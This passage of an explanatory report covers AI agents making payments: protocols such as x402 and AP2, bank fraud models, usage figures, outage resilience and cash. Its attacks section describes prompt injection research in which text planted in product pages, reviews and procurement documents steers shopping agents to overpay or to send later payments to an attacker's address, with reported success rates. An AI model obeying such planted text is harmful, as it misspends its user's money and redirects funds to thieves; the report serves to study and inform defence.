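Agents also buy services from other computers, such as a single answer from an AI model or one database search. A card fee could easily exceed the price of such a purchase. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, instead uses stablecoins, which are privately issued tokens pegged to a currency. Payments are mostly in USDC, which tracks the US dollar.

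Web servers have a long-reserved reply, numbered 402, that means "payment required". When an agent requests paid data, the server sends this reply with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request. A company called a facilitator can check the signature and settle the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The server then releases the data. The customer needs no account with the seller and doesn't approve each payment.

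The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, works similarly but lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments against it. Dune, a data company that sells through the protocol, says this avoids a separate blockchain transaction for every request.

Every stablecoin transfer needs an update to the ledger, so stablecoins are not bearer money as banknotes are. USDC's issuer can also freeze the tokens at an address, so an agent's wallet can be blocked from making payments, just as a bank account can.

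The schemes overlap. AP2 can carry x402 payments, and by July 2026 Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google had joined the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Visa has also announced a partnership with OpenAI.

### Who can stop the agent and who bears a loss

| Scheme | Who holds the credential | Limits | Who can revoke it | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's wallet provider | Price, total budget, goods, shops, dates | The user, if the agent's app allows it; the wallet provider or network can cancel tokens | Depends on the payment method's rules |
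| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop's payment provider, which issues the token | One order, a maximum charge and an expiry time | The token expires after one use | Usually the shop, as with its other online orders |
| Visa | Visa, until the agent collects it | The instruction that the user approved | The user, the issuer or Visa | Depends on card rules |
| Mastercard | The agent's platform | Spending, shops and session length | The issuer or Mastercard | Depends on card rules |
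| x402 | The agent's wallet | The amount signed for each request, and the wallet's balance | Whoever controls the wallet; the stablecoin's issuer can freeze it | The payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

Signed records settle some disputes better than others. If the shop sends Maria the wrong shoes, its signed order proves the mistake, and she can dispute the charge as usual. If a $260 payment goes through despite her $200 limit, one of the companies that should have checked the mandate made an error.

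Disputes are harder to settle when an agent stays within its limits but buys something Maria didn't want. Suppose she asked for red shoes, but the agent's list allowed red or blue and she approved it without reading it carefully. The mandate would then be evidence against her. In the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but it could argue that she authorised this one. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others. According to its documentation, a card network would be expected to compare the complaint with the signed record. The record that protects shops from false complaints could therefore also make it harder for customers to reverse an agent's honest mistake.

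Payments through x402 offer much less protection because the protocol does not cover refunds or disputes, according to Stablecoin Insider. The lack of coverage hardly matters for a two-cent database search, but it would for a $200 pair of shoes.

### The AI inside banks and card networks

Maria's agent works for her, and she can stop using it. Banks and card networks also run their own AI, which customers don't choose and rarely notice. These models score payments for fraud and flag activity as suspicious, which can lead a bank to close an account. Payment companies use similar software to route each payment in a way that is cheap or likely to succeed.

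Visa says it prevented $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023, VentureBeat reports. Automated models do much of this work, though the figure doesn't show how many legitimate payments they blocked. Since 2020 Visa has also offered a form of stand-in processing in which, when a card issuer's computers are down, a model estimates whether the issuer would have approved a payment. AI can therefore keep cards working during an issuer's outage, as long as the shop can still reach the network.

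A payment company's AI can mistake a customer's AI agent for a fraudster. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025) explains that shops have spent decades tuning fraud systems to detect behaviour that doesn't look human, so agents' purchases often trigger them. Forestell is Visa's product chief, and Visa sells a remedy called the *Trusted Agent Protocol*. It gives approved agents a cryptographic signature that shops can check to tell them apart from malicious bots. It also gives Visa a say in which agents shops will trust.

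If Maria's agent breaks down, she can buy the shoes herself, but if the card issuer's fraud model starts rejecting legitimate payments, she can't use that card with or without an agent.

### How much agents buy

AI agents still make few payments in practice. Lumar, a company that audits websites, found no verified case of an outside company using AP2 in live operation as of July 2026. According to Eco, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the first big test of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on the shopping platform Shopify had adopted it. The protocol continues. Also in March 2026, Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed what *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, calls Europe's first live payment by an AI agent.

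The best figures are for x402, because its payments appear on public ledgers. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total. Visa handles that many payments in about seven hours. Spark's *x402* cites Coinbase's figure of 69,000 active agents in April 2026.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports data from Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, on the 138 million x402 payments made on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, by September. About 87 per cent were for between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents, and the largest category was access to AI models. The average payment in TRM Labs' data is about 26 cents, so if those payments follow a similar pattern, at least two-thirds of the money came from the other 13 per cent.

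Even these totals may overstate agents' activity. The ledger shows which wallet paid but not whether an AI agent controlled it, and a company could cheaply pay itself thousands of times to look popular. Counting every signed USDC transfer of the same kind would be even more misleading. Bitquery found $2.59 billion of these transfers in August 2026 alone, but 90 per cent of the money moved on one blockchain that carried under 2 per cent of the payments. Transfers that large look more like people or exchanges moving funds than agents buying data.

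The consultancy McKinsey expects agents to handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030, according to *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026). That forecast covers all kinds of shopping through agents, so x402's $52.7 million does not directly measure progress towards it. But the figures so far do not show ordinary shoppers moving to agents in large numbers.

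### No offline mode

None of these schemes can complete a payment offline. The AI model usually runs in a data centre, so the agent needs a connection even to choose the goods. It must also reach the shop's website and the company that issues the token, and the user has to prove their identity to approve the purchase. A card payment then needs online authorisation, and a stablecoin payment needs a working blockchain.

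Suppose this adds four links to the eight in the card payment described at the start, and each of the twelve works 99.9 per cent of the time. Purchases would then fail for about 105 hours a year, up from 70. Agents can retry automatically, so many of these failures would only delay an order.

A shop could check the signature on a mandate offline with a stored public key, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had already used up the budget elsewhere. The chip in an offline card keeps a running total of spending, but an agent in a data centre has no such chip at the till.

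During a long outage, an agent could only wait and try again. Maria could wait a week for her shoes, but a household that relied on an agent to buy its food would need someone to go to a shop with cash or a card that works offline.

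## Failures and attacks when AI runs payments

An AI agent that loses its connection can only wait, but AI can also make payments go wrong while every connection works, for instance by misspending a customer's money or helping criminals find flaws in a bank's software. By early December 2026, the only effect of AI that officials and bankers had linked to large interruptions in payments was defenders' rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

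### Agents that pay too much or pay the wrong person

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where an AI model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction. The attack works because the model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the request from the rest.

*AgentLAB* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose score depended on finding a low price. On unaltered pages, agents chose items close to the cheapest. After researchers added text to the search results and product pages, such as a claim that premium products last three times as long, the agent bought a shirt for $49.99 although it had seen one for $13.71. The added text generally pushed agents towards items that cost two to three times as much.

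Signed mandates, which AP2 uses to prove what a customer allowed, would not catch this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a test of an AP2 shopping agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers changed how the agent ranked products by putting instructions in the product descriptions. The resulting mandate was valid but didn't match what the user wanted. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), AP2 mainly protects the signed mandates and receipts, not the catalogue data and other material the agent reads before anyone signs. A price limit still caps the loss, but the $49.99 shirt would pass every check under a $60 limit.

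An attack on a web page can also affect an AI agent's payments after the agent has left the page. In an example from *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), an attacker posted a forged answer under a monitor's product listing, claiming that the shop had changed its payment address. The agent saved this as a standing note, so later orders would send money to the attacker. It also completed the task its user had set, so the user had no obvious reason to check.

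Agents become easier to mislead as their users give them more freedom. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop. The attack success rate fell by about 12 and 17 percentage points when the researchers removed wording that let the agent complete purchases or use its own judgement. Agents that handle business purchasing can also be misled. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 trials in which researchers planted instructions in industrial documents. About 65 per cent of the attacks succeeded overall, and 63 per cent succeeded on procurement tasks.

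Dishonest sellers can cheat an agent without planting any instructions. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a small budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The agents paid in real USDC, the dollar stablecoin, through the x402 protocol. In 26 of the tasks the main challenge was a trap, such as a price above the listed one or a second bill for something the agent had already bought. The results varied enormously:

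| Model (company) | Ordinary tasks passed, out of 54 | Trap tasks passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 54 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 54 | 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 44 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 51 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 34 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the most worrying case because it handled ordinary purchases well, so a customer who had watched it shop at honest sellers for a month would have had little warning that it would pay a dishonest one. When a seller billed it again for data it had already bought, it paid all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine times.

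The sums were tiny and each model attempted each task only once, but the gaps between the models are far too large to be due to chance. The traps did not use planted instructions, so the tests don't show how well the best models resist them. Two of the injection experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more than a year old, so today's best models may do better.

Ordinary software could stop most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues recorded. Repeat bills and inflated prices made up 112 of the 141 successful scams, and a program can compare each bill with past receipts and the listed price before paying.

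### Many agents acting at once

A misled agent harms one customer, but many agents running on the same model could harm a whole bank, because they might all reach the same decision within minutes. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble. Human customers hear it at different times and some never react, but agents that manage savings could all read the same report and move the money at once. The bank would have to sell assets quickly, often at a loss, and if it ran out of money, its customers' cards and transfers could stop working.

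Bank runs can be very fast even without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a run on a bank with 15 depositors, each an AI agent. In each of 12 rounds, the agents chose whether to withdraw. The bank paid them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it. The bank would have survived if enough depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77 per cent of the simulations. It failed every time with four of the seven models and survived about half the time with the other three.

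Letting depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing cut the failure rate to 26 per cent. The coalition worked best when many depositors joined before withdrawals sped up.

The experiment gives good evidence that capable models can start a bank run without being told to. It gives weaker evidence about the danger of sharing a model, because all the agents in each trial used the same one and there was no comparison group of mixed models to show how much this contributed. Fu and colleagues also set the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail.

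*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates the 2023 banking crisis and suggests that a bank's own strength still affects whether it survives a run. In the simulation, trouble spread from Silicon Valley Bank to First Republic, which lost 40 per cent of its deposits and failed, but a sounder regional bank lost only 6 per cent and survived.

Regulators are watching for this kind of herding. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20, examined how heavily financial firms rely on a few AI suppliers that would be hard to replace. According to A-Team Insight, it recommends watching for common data or pre-trained models that could make firms act alike. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing whether AI herding could worsen market selloffs.

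The risk to payments is still mostly in the future. According to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its Financial Policy Committee found in April 2026 that firms were not yet using AI agents in a way that threatened the whole financial system. The committee warned that this could change quickly and asked for more work on agents in payments.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest American banks would let customers' AI agents see accounts but not move money by themselves. While that rule lasts, an agent can alarm a customer of those banks, but the customer has to make the withdrawal.

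### Faster attacks and rushed repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Days later, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks to discuss the risk, according to *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026).

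Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England called British banks "prepared". Three weeks later, the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA warned that the latest AI models could already hack better than a skilled person, faster and at lower cost. They urged firms to plan for the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

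In May, Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that the ECB wanted banks to repair flaws faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations. On 7 July the ECB asked the heads of about 110 banks to send in action plans by 31 October, according to Colliander (2026) in *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*.

Banks then had to make the repairs. By October, Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Mythos and other models had found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026).

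On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed payments for its customers and for people at other banks who were sending them money. Thousands reported problems, including with Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. The bank blamed a software bug in its own hardware system and said there had been no cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week.

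Bank executives privately told members of Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI had caused the week's outages, according to a newspaper report with three unnamed sources cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later gave a similar explanation in public (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Their explanation is compatible with JPMorgan's account, because a repair can contain a bug or expose an old one. But Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained the outages, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

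The number of repairs makes the explanation plausible. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in a thousand broke something in a bank's payment system, the bank would have a failure about every six months at 170 fixes a month and about every three weeks at 1,400. With 1,400 fixes, it would also have less time to test each one beforehand.

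Most of the repairs fix flaws that no attacker is known to have exploited. Of 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers had exploited 1,363, or about one in 73, according to a security specialist quoted in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Banks can't avoid most of this work because they don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

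No bank or regulator appears to have publicly traced a payment outage to an attack that used AI. Such an attack might affect shops the way a more conventional one did in February 2026, when criminals hit the American payment processor BridgePay with ransomware, which locks a company's computers until it pays a ransom. Some shops and local governments could then take only cash. Tronco doesn't link that attack to AI.

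### AI on the defenders' side

Banks also use AI to catch criminals. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes an agent at a large international bank that proposes new rules for spotting fraud, drawing on a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Staff approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the 2026 financial year from a year earlier.

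We can't tell from a comparison with the previous year how much of that fall the agent caused, and the figure leaves out any honest customers the new rules blocked. But the design has a clear advantage for resilience. Because staff approve fixed rules, the bank could switch off the agent and keep using the last approved set.

AI has so far helped more with finding software flaws than with fixing them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. He hopes repairs will peak and then fall as firms work through the old flaws, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. The outages would then be a temporary effect of making software safer, but only if firms clear the backlog faster than better models add to it. Microsoft was still fixing more than 1,200 flaws in November.

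### A week without automated approval

Suppose attackers tamper with the software that approves payments, and banks have to switch it off for a week. Electricity, phones and the banks' account records still work. If the attack affected only the AI fraud models, banks could go back to simple checks, such as whether the card is valid and the account holds enough money. Payments would continue, but with more fraud and more mistaken refusals.

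The harder case is one in which no bank computer may approve anything without a person. Online authorisation, phone transfers and cash machine withdrawals would all stop. Sweden would be better placed than most countries, because it has a week-long scheme for offline cards:

| Payment | Cash | Offline cards | Bank staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Yes, for households with a reserve | Yes, for most adults | Could hand out notes at branches |
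| Fuel | Yes, at staffed stations | Yes for cars, at staffed stations | Little help |
| Salaries | No | No | Yes, by approving whole payrolls |
| Supplier payments | Small ones only | No | The most urgent ones |
| Benefits | Only as notes over a counter | Could tide some people over | Yes, a few large files |

Offline cards would have to cover most food purchases, since only about 40 per cent of Swedish households have the recommended amount of cash. But a terminal lets the card's chip approve a purchase only when the terminal gets no answer from the issuer, so if the banks' systems refused every request, they would block offline payments too. For offline payments to work, the banks would have to leave requests unanswered, or the acquirers would have to switch terminals to offline mode. Teenagers and others with online-only cards would need cash, which they would have to get from a branch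 or a relative because the cash machines would be off.

Most countries have less to fall back on. OMFIF, a central banking think tank, and Giesecke+Devrient surveyed 25 central banks in 2026, and 92 per cent said offline payments in their country were unavailable or limited. Giesecke+Devrient makes banknotes and payment technology, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but the answers came from the central banks. In an outage, people in those countries would have to live on the cash they had at home and whatever credit their local shop gave them.

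Drivers could pay for fuel at staffed stations by offline card or in cash. Lorries are a bigger problem because 400 litres of diesel would cost SEK 7,200 if the price were SEK 18 a litre, well above the floor limit of SEK 2,000. Hauliers would need to buy on account and pay the invoice later. Large hauliers could probably arrange this, but a driver with one lorry might not be able to.

The country has too few banknotes to pay everyone's wages in cash, but bank staff could approve the usual transfers because each employer sends its payroll as a single file. If there are 300,000 employers and a bank employee spends ten minutes on each file, comparing the total and the number of workers with the month before, the checks would take 50,000 hours, or a week's work for 1,250 people. Such a quick check would miss a thief who had changed a single worker's account number.

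**Supplier payments.** Bank staff could not approve every payment. At three minutes each, an employee would get through 800 a week, so the country's 60 million weekly transfers and direct debits would need 75,000 people. The banks would have to approve the urgent payments and leave the rest. Most suppliers could wait, but a small bakery that needs this week's income to buy flour could run out. The cause of the failure would make little difference to such a firm. PYMNTS's *Cyberattack or Outage?* (2026) makes the same point about companies' finance chiefs.

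Benefits are the easiest payments for staff to approve, because a few state agencies pay millions of people using large payment files. But claimants whose cards work only online would receive their money on time and be unable to use it without going to a branch. Paying part of the benefit in notes, at a counter that could check identity, would help them more than a faster transfer.

The American outages in November were far milder. JPMorgan's customers kept access to their money, and the bank expected to restore service the same day.

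### Can cash slow down automated systems?

One argument for cash is that it acts as a brake on automated systems, because software cannot hold banknotes. A hijacked AI agent cannot spend the cash in its owner's drawer, because every cash payment needs a person to hand over the notes. Notes also take time to move. The $40 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw in one day would weigh about 400 tonnes in $100 notes.

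But those customers didn't need notes because they could transfer their money to other banks. Cash slows a run only when people can't make transfers and have to withdraw notes instead. Sweden's notes and coins are worth about one week of household consumption, and software can move nearly all the rest of the country's money.

Software can also hold money without a bank. The agents Chen and colleagues tested spent stablecoins straight from a digital wallet. If banks switched off automated approval, such agents could keep paying any seller that accepted stablecoins, unless the coins' issuer froze their wallets. Criminals could also use AI to persuade people to withdraw cash and hand it over, as human fraudsters already do.

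The more convincing argument for cash is that it makes automated systems easier to switch off. A regulator who suspects that the banks' approval software is unsafe will hesitate to stop it if people can't buy food the next day. If most households can pay for a week by other means, the regulator can act early, and a false alarm does much less harm. Offline cards give some of the same freedom, though the issuers' software sets the cards' limits.

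### Payments between banks

A serious objection to relying on cash is that it cannot replace payments between banks, which matter more than payments in shops. Each day T2, the euro area's settlement system, moves roughly the value of all euro banknotes in circulation. If banks stopped paying one another for a week, wages would not arrive and companies could not pay large debts, however much cash people had at home.

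People could approve many of these payments by hand if the settlement system, T2, still worked. T2 handles roughly 400,000 payments a day. At three minutes each, approving them all would take 2,500 people an eight-hour day, spread over all the banks in the euro area. If T2 failed, its emergency channel could carry very little, as the February 2025 outage showed. Banks would then depend mainly on their trust in one another and the central bank's willingness to lend to them.

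The objection therefore shows that a country needs a separate plan for payments between banks, but a plan for shops is still worth having because shop payments and interbank payments can fail separately. Shops in the euro area kept taking cards on the day T2 failed. When ransomware stopped BridgePay, American shops needed cash even though banks could still pay one another.
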